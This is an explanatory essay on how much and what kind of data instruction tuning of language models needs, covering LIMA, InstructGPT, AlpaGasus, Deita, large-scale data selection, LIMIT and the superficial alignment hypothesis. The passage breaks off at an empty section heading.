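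Nakano and colleagues collected demonstrations because a base model would not have learned the format of the commands. They thought that the pretrained model already had many of the underlying skills, including reading comprehension. They held this view, which is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, 17 months before LIMA. They expected that imitating people would not take a model far beyond human performance, so they also collected comparisons. Their best model used a reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, and raters preferred the chosen answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time. The team also treated the amount of data as an open question and measured how its results changed with the size of the dataset.

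InstructGPT, in March 2022, covered a much wider range of requests with 12,725 training demonstrations. Contractors wrote the prompts for 11,295 of these, mostly at the start of the project, when OpenAI had few instruction-like requests from customers. Once customers were supplying such requests, OpenAI put most of its effort into rankings. For training, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors write responses to 1,430 customer prompts and rank responses to 26,584.

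OpenAI could probably have afforded more than 13,000 demonstrations. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took about 0.1% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, and the team reported that data collection and training together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 had. OpenAI may have stopped there because it didn't expect more demonstrations to help as much as rankings did. But it may also have been short of time, or of contractors who could write good answers, since it had only about 40, chosen through a screening test.

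The InstructGPT team chose its supervised models by reward-model score rather than validation loss, because human ratings kept improving after the loss suggested overfitting. Overfitting is a common sign that a model needs more data, so a team that looked only at the loss might have concluded that it had to collect more examples.

### OpenAI's test of the large collections

Ouyang and colleagues also compared their demonstrations with the large public datasets FLAN and T0, tuning copies of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on each. The versions they tested had each trained on 896,000 examples without repeats, about 70 times the number in OpenAI's demonstration set. Raters compared these models with the one tuned only on the demonstrations, using prompts from customers whose requests were not in OpenAI's training data.

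| Training after GPT-3's pretraining | Training data | Win rate against the demonstrations-only model |
|---|---|---|
| T0 data | 896,000 examples | 26.8% |
| FLAN data | 896,000 examples | 29.8% |
| OpenAI's demonstrations, then RLHF | About 13,000 demonstrations and 33,000 ranked prompts | 73.4% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. But InstructGPT was also trained with RLHF, so the first two rows of the table, which compare models that had only supervised training, are more informative about dataset size. The paper's introduction calls the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the demonstrations-only model, which understates a margin of roughly 70 to 30.

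Ouyang and colleagues also scored the FLAN model's responses with a reward model during training, and the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples. They concluded that longer training was unlikely to help and that the public datasets were not diverse enough for what customers wanted. Still, they suggested that the broadest model would combine both kinds of data.

The comparison strongly favoured OpenAI's data. Its demonstrations included prompts from the same service as the test prompts, and the raters came from the team of contractors who had written the demonstrations. The result shows that 13,000 examples suited to a purpose can work better than 900,000 that are not, but leaves open how well 900,000 suitable examples would have worked. Still, anyone who read the paper in 2022 knew that training on a large instruction dataset could give much worse results than training on a small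 one.

### An argument that LIMA inherited

An academic argument for small datasets also predates LIMA. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (Kirstain et al., 2021) compared adding labelled examples with using a larger model. Larger models did better throughout, but the benefit of extra examples depended on the format of the task. For classification, multiple-choice questions and questions whose answers appear in a given passage, a few hundred more examples could help as much as billions of extra parameters. For questions the model had to answer without such a passage, extra examples didn't help.

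Kirstain and colleagues suggested that open questions require a model to recall specific facts, and that one example teaches it little about the facts needed for another. When the range of possible answers is restricted, the same way of solving the task works across examples, so the model can learn it from little data.

Zhou and colleagues cite this paper when they argue that, if their hypothesis is right, a small dataset should be enough. The two papers also share an author, Omer Levy. The connection is looser than the citation suggests, because Kirstain and colleagues studied conventional tasks, while LIMA's prompts mostly call for long, open-ended responses. Zhou and colleagues kept the idea that a model can learn some things from a few examples because every example demonstrates the same thing.

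### Separating belief from practice

A large dataset is weak evidence that its makers believed in volume if they could enlarge it at almost no cost, as they could with the templated collections. Each written demonstration costs money, so the number a team collects before stopping is better evidence of how much it values another one. OpenAI stopped at thousands and Anthropic began with 14, and both then turned to collecting comparisons of model outputs. If these laboratories believed in volume, it was mainly in the volume of feedback.

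Researchers' explicit claims are better evidence of what they believed than their spending, but few of those claims support the usual story that the field favoured volume before 2023. The FLAN, T0 and OPT-IML teams all emphasised the range of datasets or tasks. The clearest endorsement of more examples, in the BELLE study, appeared only in 2023, the same year as LIMA.

The best evidence from the period for the volume view comes from people who were arguing against it. Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, contrasted its finding that performance plateaued at 64 examples per task with the conventional wisdom in supervised learning that more data usually helps. Researchers who moved into instruction tuning from supervised learning probably brought that expectation with them, but it is weaker than a belief that adding examples is the main way to improve a model.

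Missing experiments are harder to interpret. The FLAN and T0 teams did not test the number of examples separately. They may have taken the benefit of more examples for granted, or thought the number unimportant. FLAN's limit of 30,000 examples per dataset fits the second explanation better, since a team that thought examples were the main source of improvement would have had little reason to discard so many. The InstructGPT paper doesn't show how performance changed with the number of demonstrations either, and nobody takes that as a sign that OpenAI held the volume view.

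The claim that the field held the volume view before 2023 is therefore only partly right. Published research on instruction tuning normally used very large datasets, and many researchers probably expected more data to help. But there is little evidence that most of them considered the number of examples the main thing to increase, and good evidence that some influential teams did not. Published papers are an incomplete record of what researchers thought. A survey of researchers from 2022 would be more direct evidence, but neither LIMA nor LIMIT cites one.

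### Benchmarks and assistants

Companies produced many of the largest multitask collections. Google built FLAN and both Flan mixtures, and Meta built OPT-IML. The difference between the two records is therefore not fully explained by academics collecting multitask data at scale while the laboratories building assistants bought fewer, more expensive demonstrations, though that explanation fits InstructGPT and the volunteers who wrote T0's templates.

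Google seems to have used both approaches on the same base model. FLAN started from LaMDA-PT, the pretrained version of Google's dialogue system LaMDA. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* names LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher as models tuned with feedback from "very small sets of crowdworkers". This doesn't establish how much data LaMDA needed, because a few workers can produce many examples. It does show that researchers saw LaMDA's tuning as depending on close work with a few people, which is very different from running templates over existing datasets.

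A project's purpose explains the difference better than the kind of institution behind it. Teams that wanted to improve benchmark scores could reuse labelled datasets, which already contained correct answers and were available in huge quantities. Those building an assistant needed long, conversational responses, which few existing datasets contained, so they had to pay people to write them. Both groups used the amount of data they could afford with their method, and neither needed a theory about how much was enough.

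This would also explain why the change seemed so sudden. *LIMIT* attributes the move away from ever-larger datasets to the release of Meta's LLaMA models and the launch of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Before LLaMA, few researchers outside the large companies had a base model strong enough to make a good assistant. Once they had one, many of them switched from trying to raise benchmark scores to trying to reproduce ChatGPT, and smaller sets of conversational examples suited that goal better. This new goal probably accounts for some of the apparent change of opinion about data in 2023.

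### The "LIMA principle"

Later accounts tend to leave out the earlier work on small datasets. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), for example, titles a section on supervised fine-tuning "Data Quality: The LIMA Principle", which attaches LIMA's name to a general rule. One heading is not enough to show how the whole field remembers the episode.

Roitman's heading also shifts the emphasis from quantity to quality. LIMA's title is about quantity, and its most quoted number is 1,000. Solaiman and Dennison had already drawn the lesson about quality in 2021, when they replaced their own answers with a professional writer's. LIMA's contribution was to test a small dataset on a wide range of requests, using a base model that other researchers could obtain, and to compare the result publicly with the best commercial assistants.

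## Whether data quality or the choice of test explains the small-set results

Calling LIMA's result a principle of data quality implies that its 1,000 examples worked because they were good, and that Alpaca's 52,000 did worse because many were bad. LIMA's test may instead have favored a way of answering that a model can learn from 1,000 examples, in which case other tests would have shown what the model still lacked. For a developer with a large dataset, filtering the data should be enough if quality explains the result, but if the test explains it, filtering may produce a model that people like even though it gets more answers wrong.

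### Filtering Alpaca's data

In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) tested the quality explanation on Alpaca's examples, so the same model had written all the responses they compared. They had ChatGPT score each response for accuracy from 0 to 5, and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 examples that scored at least 4.5. They then used Alpaca's training script to tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

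GPT-4 compared AlpaGasus with Alpaca on 730 prompts from four test sets, judging each pair of responses in both orders because model judges can favour whichever comes first. AlpaGasus won on all four test sets at both model sizes. Three people also judged responses to 160 of the prompts. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. AlpaGasus also beat a model tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca examples, so the gain came from which examples the team kept. All the models trained for the same number of epochs, so Alpaca lost despite making more than five times as many updates.

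This is good evidence that poor examples hurt performance, but AlpaGasus does not show that quantity stops mattering once the examples are good. When Chen and colleagues trained on 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 of the filtered examples, the largest set did best on every test set, and it took about 6,000 to match Alpaca. Quality was the same throughout, so either the additional examples or the longer training that came with them helped.

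Benchmark evaluations showed a smaller benefit from filtering. AlpaGasus led Alpaca by less than a point on tests of reasoning, reading comprehension and programming, and fell behind it on MMLU. The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score was 36.9 with 9,000 random examples, 38.8 with the filtered set and 40.9 with all 52,000. Filtering therefore raised the score by about two points over random selection, and adding back some 43,000 examples that ChatGPT had marked down raised it by another two.

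The filter also changed the mix of tasks, because it scored examples one at a time, with no check on how many of each kind it removed. It kept only 85 of the 718 coding examples, a cut of 88%, compared with 82% for the whole dataset. AlpaGasus showed no advantage on coding requests, which Chen and colleagues attributed to this loss.

Filtering seems to help less when the responses are better to begin with. The team repeated the experiment on a version of Alpaca's data with responses written by GPT-4. The filter kept 13,721 examples, about a quarter of the set. On two of the four test sets, the model tuned on these examples did better than one tuned on the full set, and the team described the overall results as comparable.

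### The longest thousand responses

Zhao and colleagues used a much simpler rule and selected the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. They reasoned that long responses contain more information and are harder for a model to memorise. GPT-4 preferred a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 tuned on this set in 46% of comparisons and one tuned on LIMA's examples in 28%, and the rest were ties. Tuning on the longest responses also beat tuning on the full Alpaca set and on the 1,000 examples that ChatGPT had scored highest.

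This result is hard to explain by data quality because the two selections barely overlapped. Most of the longest responses scored 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have discarded them. Either ChatGPT's accuracy score is a poor measure of what makes an example useful, or the judges were rewarding something other than accuracy.

A difference in training also weakens the comparison with the full Alpaca set. Training on the full set ran for three epochs with examples cut off at 512 tokens, while training on the sets of 1,000 ran for 15 epochs with a limit of 2,048 tokens. However, Zhao and colleagues also compared the 9,000 longest examples with AlpaGasus's 9,000 under identical settings, and the longest examples again gave better results.

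With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on LIMA's examples to the one tuned on the thousand long responses. The team then had GPT-3.5 criticise each long response and write a better one. Models tuned on the rewritten set beat LIMA-tuned models by 60% to 20% on average across three base models. With the smaller Llama 2, the rewriting also raised the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model, from 3.2% to 6.0%. The prompts and the number of examples were unchanged, so the better-written responses clearly affected the judge's verdicts.

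### Whether judges simply prefer length

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two responses regardless of content. It could produce these results by itself, since a model tuned on long responses usually writes long ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the model tuned on Alpaca's thousand longest responses wrote responses about three times as long as the model tuned on the full dataset did.

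Zhao and colleagues tested this in several ways, some more convincing than others. They prevented the rival Alpaca models from ending a response before 150 tokens, which made their responses about as long as those of the model tuned on long examples. The judges still preferred the model tuned on long examples, but forcing a model to continue past its normal stopping point probably makes its answer worse. With Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model, the team instead asked for a certain number of paragraphs. Responses from the version tuned on all of Alpaca then averaged 197 tokens, slightly more than the 184 from the version tuned on long examples, but still lost.

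The team also asked people to compare the model tuned on the longest thousand examples with the one tuned on all of Alpaca, and told them to ignore length. They preferred the first model in 71% of 425 judgements. People may not be able to ignore length completely, but this result and the Mistral experiment make it unlikely that length bias explains the whole advantage over Alpaca.

The advantage over LIMA is less certain, because the human study didn't include LIMA. LIMA's training responses were more than twice as long as those in the longest thousand. The two models wrote responses of similar length on the main test prompts, but the LIMA-tuned model's were about a quarter shorter on AlpacaEval 2.0. The ranking also reversed on benchmarks. Averaged over four tests of knowledge and reasoning, the base model scored 53.1%, the model tuned on the longest thousand about 54%, and the LIMA-tuned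 model 55.9%.

Direct comparisons may also make small differences look large. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions with follow-ups, on which GPT-4 usually scores each response from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another. A model trained on a thousand random Alpaca examples scored 3.74, the same as one trained on all 52,000, and a model trained on the thousand longest scored 3.96. But when PaLM 2, a Google model, compared responses side by side, it rated those of the model trained on the longest examples better than those of the model trained on random ones 72% of the time, and worse 10% of the time. The two tests used different judges, so the format may not be the only reason for the contrast.

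Selecting for length also makes the dataset larger than its number of examples suggests. A thousand long responses contain far more text than a thousand average ones, so some of the apparent benefit of better quality may come from training on more text.

### Selecting for difficulty, quality and variety

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, developed Deita, a method that selects for three properties together. They had found that ChatGPT gives most examples nearly the same score when it scores them one at a time. So they took 2,000 Alpaca examples, had ChatGPT repeatedly make each instruction harder, five times in all, and asked it to rank and score the six versions together. They then trained a small LLaMA model to predict these difficulty scores, and a second model to predict quality in the same way, using responses that ChatGPT had improved in stages.

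Deita scores each example in a large pool by multiplying its predicted difficulty by its predicted quality. It then selects examples from the highest score down, skipping any that are too similar to one already chosen, until it has the required number.

The main pool contained 300,000 examples, many of them conversations with ChatGPT. The scores below are for a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on different selections.

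| Training set | Examples | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Deita's selection | 6,000 | 6.46 |
| Random selection | 6,000 | 5.84 |
| Highest ChatGPT scores, as in AlpaGasus | 6,000 | 5.61 |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 4.29 |

AlpaGasus's method did worse than random selection here, although to save money the team used ChatGPT to score only 50,000 of the candidates. LIMA's low score is hard to interpret because the dataset had a sixth as many examples, and almost none of them included follow-up questions like those in MT-Bench. ChatGPT also had not written LIMA's responses, and a GPT-4 judge may well give higher scores to ChatGPT's style.

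In a separate experiment, training on 3,000 examples selected by Deita matched training on the full pool of 300,000. Adding more of the examples it selected improved the score at first and then lowered it, and Liu and colleagues concluded that even a good pool contains a limited amount of really useful data. This is the most favourable result for the curated-set view, but it comes from one judged test with 80 questions.

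The benchmark evidence for Deita is weaker than it first appears. The original LLaMA averaged 4.1 points higher across four benchmarks when tuned on 10,000 examples chosen by Deita than on 10,000 random ones. Most of this lead came from a 13-point difference on MMLU. With Llama 2, the lead was only 0.1 points on MMLU and 1.4 on average.

The source of the data had a larger effect than filtering for quality. Liu and colleagues also built a weaker pool of 100,000 examples from Alpaca, Flan and two other datasets. Selecting for quality alone raised the MT-Bench score by 0.74 in the weaker pool and by 0.35 in the better one, so a developer who starts with good data has less to gain from filtering. But the model trained on the filtered examples from the weaker pool scored only 5.67, while the model trained on a random selection from the better pool scored 5.84.

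### Pools of a million examples

Evidence that selection methods work usually comes from pools of tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested six of these methods on OpenHermes 2.5, which has about a million examples from 16 sources, and on 440,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. The researchers used each method to select 10,000 examples and also drew five random sets of the same size.

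The table shows average scores on benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. The random column gives the mean of the five draws.

| Base model and pool | Untuned | Random 10,000 | Best of six methods | Chosen by length | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, OpenHermes | 43.2 | 53.0 | 53.5 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, WildChat | 43.2 | 53.4 | 54.6 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
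| Qwen2 7B, OpenHermes | 52.9 | 58.1 | 59.6 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, WildChat | 52.9 | 59.2 | 60.5 | 58.6 | 61.7 |

Training on a random 1% or 2% of the pool produced between 70% and 89% of the improvement from training on the whole pool. This is a strong argument against the volume view, and it doesn't depend on data quality, because the random examples were no better on average than the rest.

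None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection. The significance test could easily have missed a modest advantage, since it compared one run of each method with only five random draws. On WildChat with Qwen2, three methods scored higher than all five random draws. But with many comparisons, a few good results could have come from luck.

Xia and colleagues left out methods that need a stronger model to score the data, because scoring a million examples would cost too much. Their result doesn't directly contradict AlpaGasus or Deita, but it shows that cheaper ways of estimating quality stop being reliable at that scale.

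They argue that these methods fail because they reduce the variety of the data. One method, for example, mostly selected very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens. When they grouped OpenHermes by topic and took high-scoring examples from every group, results improved in six of eight comparisons. A random sample automatically keeps the variety of the original pool.

Selecting long examples from every group raised Llama 3's scores by two to three points but made little difference to Qwen2's. These benchmarks have known answers or fixed checks, so a judge's length bias can't explain the gain. A weaker base model can apparently learn something useful from long examples, as Zhao and colleagues suggested, although some of the gain may come from the extra text.

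The paper's subtitle, "Random selection is almost all you need", refers to selection methods, not dataset size. Training on the whole pool beat the average random set in all four settings. With Llama 3 on OpenHermes, the gap was 4.2 points, and nearly two-thirds of it came from a school mathematics test, where the whole pool scored 73.2 and the random sets averaged 57.2. Each model trained for three epochs, so the model given the whole pool trained about a hundred times as long, which could account for some of the difference.

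*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison and colleagues, 2025) used a pool of more than 5 million examples and found a method that consistently beat random selection. The method, RDS+, represents each example using a language model's internal activations. A model trained on 326,000 examples selected this way, about 6% of the pool, averaged 50.8 across the tests, compared with 50.9 for a model trained on the whole pool. With more than a million selected examples, the model scored higher than the one trained on the whole pool.

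All but two of the methods that Ivison and colleagues tested did worse than random selection. RDS+ also takes a lot of computation, since a model has to process the entire pool before training starts. When the team counted this computation, RDS+ was worth using only for selections of roughly 326,000 examples or more. For smaller selections, a developer would do better to use the same computation to train on more random examples. A set of 326,000 is a small part of 5 million but 326 times the size of LIMA.

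Recent results from smaller pools are similar. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compared 10,000 random examples with full pools of 52,000 to 100,000 on two models. The random sets scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower on average for one model and 0.7 to 2.7 points higher for the other. Both models were already instruction-tuned, which may explain why one of them did worse with more data. In *InstructDiff* (2026), a random tenth of a mathematics pool scored 27.9 and the full pool 27.2. The study's own selection method scored 29.8, so careful selection can still beat random choice in pools of this size.

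*Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) suggests that "good data" partly means data that resembles the test. It selected about 8,000 training examples to suit a chosen kind of target text. This lowered the model's loss on that text more than random selection did, and the benefit sometimes matched that of doubling the dataset. When the candidate examples and the target text came from the same dataset, the gain was small. An example can therefore be valuable for one test and nearly useless for another, which makes it hard to separate the effect of data quality from that of the choice of test.

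### The same models on two kinds of test

*LIMIT*, a study by Jha, Havens and colleagues at MosaicML and Princeton, addressed the choice of test directly. The team tuned two open base models, MPT-7B and MPT-30B, on LIMA's 1,000 examples and on much larger datasets that MosaicML had built partly to improve benchmark scores. The large dataset for MPT-7B, Instruct-v1, had 59,300 examples, mostly with short answers. The one for MPT-30B, Instruct-v3, had 56,200 examples, including a lot of reading comprehension and some mathematics.

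Each model then took two tests. One was a collection of 34 benchmarks in five categories, including world knowledge and reading comprehension. Some of these are multiple-choice, so the team corrected for guessing. If a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of random guesses, the corrected score is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}$$

A model that answers 30% of four-option questions correctly, where guessing gives 25%, scores only 0.07. In the other test, GPT-4 chose between two models' responses to LIMA's 300 test prompts. The team repeated this with three sets of responses and averaged the results.

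On the benchmarks, tuning on LIMA improved both base models, but tuning on the large datasets improved them more. To test whether size was the reason, Jha and colleagues tuned both models on small random samples from the large datasets. For MPT-7B, 5,000 examples were enough to match the full 59,300, and for MPT-30B, 1,000 were enough to match 56,200. The LIMA-tuned models therefore scored lower because their examples were the wrong kind for these benchmarks, not because they had too few.

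GPT-4 ranked the models differently. The last column shows how often it preferred each model to one with the same base that was tuned only on LIMA.

| Base model | Training set | Examples | Benchmark average | Preferred to the LIMA-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | Sample of Instruct-v1 | 5,000 | Same as full set | 40.9% |
| MPT-7B | All of Instruct-v1 | 59,300 | Above LIMA | 45.3% |
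| MPT-7B | Sample of Instruct-v1 and LIMA | 6,000 | Close to full set | 65.1% |
| MPT-30B | Sample of Instruct-v3 | 1,000 | Same as full set | 20.5% |
| MPT-30B | All of Instruct-v3 | 56,200 | Above LIMA | 39.3% |
| MPT-30B | Sample of Instruct-v3 and LIMA | 2,000 | Close to full set | 46.7% |

LIMA's examples seemed inferior on the benchmarks but superior judging by GPT-4's choices. Combining them with a small sample of the large dataset gave good results on both tests, so a developer doesn't have to choose which test to do well on.

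Jha and colleagues concluded that a dataset's composition, rather than its size, determines performance. Their benchmark results support this, but the GPT-4 results for MPT-30B fit less well. Going from 1,000 to 56,200 examples of Instruct-v3 raised the preference rate from 20.5% to 39.3%, even though those examples were less suitable for this test. The random thousand may have contained too few examples of open-ended writing, while the full set contained enough. Adding LIMA's thousand examples to the small sample still worked better than using the full set, so providing the missing kind of example was far more efficient than adding volume.

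The team acknowledged some weaknesses in the preference results. GPT-4 had to pick a winner even when two responses were equally good. The LIMA-tuned models wrote longer answers with more bullet points, and the team didn't check whether length explained GPT-4's choices. The team also tuned each model only once on each dataset, so the variation between runs is unknown. Chance could explain the smaller differences for MPT-7B, but probably not a change from 20.5% to 46.7%.

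### Conversations against Flan

Dettmers and Pagnoni (2023) had found a similar split between the two kinds of test a few months earlier. Their paper, *QLoRA*, introduced a way to fine-tune large models with much less memory, which made it practical to train more than 1,000 models on eight instruction datasets. One dataset had about 9,000 examples from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote and ranked conversations. Another had about 450,000 examples sampled from Google's second Flan mixture.

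The OpenAssistant data produced better chatbots, while the Flan data produced higher MMLU scores. The team's best models, called Guanaco, used the OpenAssistant data and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on the Vicuna benchmark, which has 80 open-ended prompts. Like LIMA's figure, this measures how highly a judge rated the answers and is weak evidence of whether the model knew as much as ChatGPT.

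The comparison between OpenAssistant and Flan doesn't isolate the effect of size any better than LIMA's comparison with Alpaca did. People wrote OpenAssistant's examples as conversations, while most of Flan's came from applying templates to academic datasets. But neither dataset was simply higher in quality, since a model trained on either one did better on tests that resembled its training data.

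### More imitation data, the same facts

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) helps check both explanations because it increased the amount of data and used both kinds of test. The team tuned open models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's responses. The tuning at first appeared successful, since human raters and judging models rated the tuned models' responses nearly as highly as ChatGPT's.

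Training on broad imitation data, however, did not raise the models' benchmark scores above those of the untuned base models, and sometimes lowered them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation improves a model's style and its ability to follow instructions, but falls short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. The crowd workers had trouble seeing this gap, probably because checking a confident answer takes more time and knowledge than noticing that it reads well.

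The imitation-model result weakens the volume view, since a very large amount of data failed to improve factual accuracy. It also weakens the evidence for the curated-set view. People wrote most of LIMA's training responses, so it wasn't an imitation model, but its raters would have had the same trouble noticing factual errors.

The exception was that imitation data did improve scores on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people had typed into Google, when the data consisted of similar questions. LIMIT's samples of benchmark-like examples had a similar effect. In both cases, the type of example mattered more than how impressive the responses looked.

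Zhao and colleagues objected that tuning can improve both judges' preference for a model and its benchmark scores. Their rewritten set of 1,000 responses raised the average on the four benchmarks from 53.1% to 56.4%. Because all the models started with the same pretraining knowledge, Zhao and colleagues suggested that good examples help a model apply what it knows to the task. Their result shows that the two kinds of test don't have to conflict, but a three-point gain on mostly multiple-choice questions is too small to show that judges can detect factual errors.

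### Data or measurement

Much of the disagreement about LIMA was about measurement. LIMIT used the same base models and datasets throughout, and the ranking of the models changed with the test. So people who claimed that 1,000 good examples were enough and people who complained that LIMA had no benchmark scores could both have been right. The first group meant enough to write answers that a judge liked, while the critics also wanted to know about knowledge and accuracy.

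The data also explain part of the small-set results. On the same tests, both human judges and GPT-4 preferred AlpaGasus, which was trained on fewer and better examples, to Alpaca. Large pools contain a lot of repetition. The ten-thousandth example often resembles the first few hundred, so a small set can do well. Benchmark scores from random samples show this most clearly, because neither careful selection nor a biased judge can explain them.

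Neither data quality nor the choice of test explains the mathematics result with Llama 3. The random sets had the same average quality as the full OpenHermes pool, and the models took the same test with definite answers, yet scores were 16 points higher after training on the full pool. Longer training may account for part of this gap, but the gap is still the clearest sign in these studies that some abilities need more than a small set.

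## Whether fine-tuning teaches style or skills

The superficial alignment hypothesis may explain why mathematics scores kept rising with more data, while ratings of chat responses often stopped improving after a few thousand examples. A few examples should be enough if fine-tuning only teaches a format, but more data should help if it builds skills or adds knowledge.

LIMA's success with a small dataset did not settle whether fine-tuning teaches style or skills. A need for many examples wouldn't settle it either, because it might take many examples to draw out a skill the model already has. Several groups have therefore looked for more direct evidence.

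### Comparing word choices

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* compared tuned models with their base models one token at a time. The tuned model first answered a request, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request q and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and asked how highly it ranked the token o_t that the tuned model had chosen next:

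$$\eta_t = 1 + \left|\{v : p_{\text{base}}(v \mid q, o_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\}\right|$$

A rank of 1 means the base model would have chosen the same token. The researchers called a position "shifted" if the rank was worse than 3.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens chosen by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned model had received only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gave similar results. The tokens on which the tuned and base models differed were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Factual words, such as "Chihuahua" in an answer about dogs, were mostly ones the base model would also have chosen. The models also agreed more as an answer went on.

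The team considered this direct evidence for the hypothesis, and it does suggest that the facts in ordinary answers come mostly from pretraining. But the base model only had to continue an answer that the tuned model had already started, whereas GPT-3, without such an opening, never started explaining the moon landing. Agreement would probably grow whatever tuning had taught, because a longer opening gives more clues about what comes next.

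The method also counts every token equally. By these averages, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice, including 16 outside its top three. If one of those 16 determines whether a solution multiplies or adds, it counts the same as a stylistic word like "However". The comparison is therefore a weak test of whether tuning improves reasoning.

### Replacing tuning with a prompt

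If a base model needs only a hint about style, a prompt should be able to provide it. The same team developed URIAL, a fixed prompt of about 1,000 tokens that describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three example exchanges. It resembles the 14 conversations that Anthropic used in 2021, but the team paid much more attention to style. The example answers typically restate the question in a friendly way, list detailed points and end with a short summary.

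GPT-4 scored responses to 800 ordinary requests from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, accuracy, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored the safety of responses to another 200. The table shows the average scores. The tuned versions are the ones each model's developer released.

| Base model | Simple template, no examples | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
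| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

The prompt, which changes none of the model's weights, did better than tuning for the two stronger base models and slightly worse for the weakest. Llama 2 70B scored 4.62 with just one example in the prompt.

The style of the examples strongly affected the scores. With Llama 2 7B, a few examples with plain answers gave an average score of 3.18. Examples retrieved from a pool of 800,000 to match each request gave 3.72, while URIAL gave 4.33 using the same three examples every time. URIAL also scored higher on accuracy than the plain examples, 4.16 against 3.56, although the model had the same knowledge in both cases. URIAL's prompt may have helped the model use that knowledge, but GPT-4 may also have rated well-organised answers as more accurate than they were.

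Open models remained weaker than OpenAI's on code, mathematics and science, with or without URIAL, and the URIAL team wrote that tuning may still be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. Later work also found limits on more general requests. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues as showing that instruction tuning can outperform prompting on better base models.

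In another reply, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues describe it, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined superficial knowledge as the performance achieved by retraining only a model's output layer, which converts its internal state into token probabilities. This was not enough for good results on school mathematics, so they concluded that tuning for reasoning involves more than superficial knowledge. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that a model may already have knowledge that one layer cannot extract. In their own tests, other small changes to a model worked much better than retraining its output layer.

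### A power law for fine-tuning

The most direct challenge to the hypothesis came from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, in which a team led from Scale AI tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take two steps to answer. All the tests had known answers or fixed checks, so a fluent wrong answer earned nothing. The team found that the score P rose as a power of the number of examples D:

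$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the paper's fit gives a = 19.47 and b = 7.66. The curve predicts a score of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with all 7,500. The measured score with 1,000 examples was 46.5%. Each doubling of the data multiplies the predicted score by about 1.095, so doubling the score takes about 200 times as much data. The paper gives a second fit for the same model and task, with a = 18.18 and b = 7.28, whose predictions differ by little more than a percentage point.

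The power law can't hold indefinitely, since the first fit would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples. Each curve was also fitted to only a handful of dataset sizes, so a logarithm might fit about as well. The fit was looser on the two-step questions, where the curve gives 28% with 1,000 examples but the team measured 36%. That test had only 100 questions, so chance could explain much of the difference. The formula matters less than the fact that mathematics scores were still rising well beyond 1,000 examples.

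The curves don't show a neat split between skills and style in how much data each needs. For Llama 3 8B, doubling the data raised the mathematics and two-step scores by about 9% of their previous values, but the coding score by only 3%. Instruction following rose by 3% or 6%, depending on the training set. Coding is surely a skill, yet extra examples helped it no more than they helped instruction following. Llama 3 may already have learned much of what the coding test required.

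To find out what the extra examples were teaching, the team had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes fell quickly with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and fell further with the full set. This is good evidence that the later examples taught more than formatting.

The result is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught a new skill. The team tested every model without solved examples in its prompt, so the results don't show how well the base model could already reason if given some. The paper acknowledges this ambiguity, stating that models can "significantly improve their reasoning, or learn to apply it effectively" after pretraining. Improved reasoning would contradict the hypothesis, but learning to apply existing reasoning is close to what its supporters believe.

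### Different abilities, different curves

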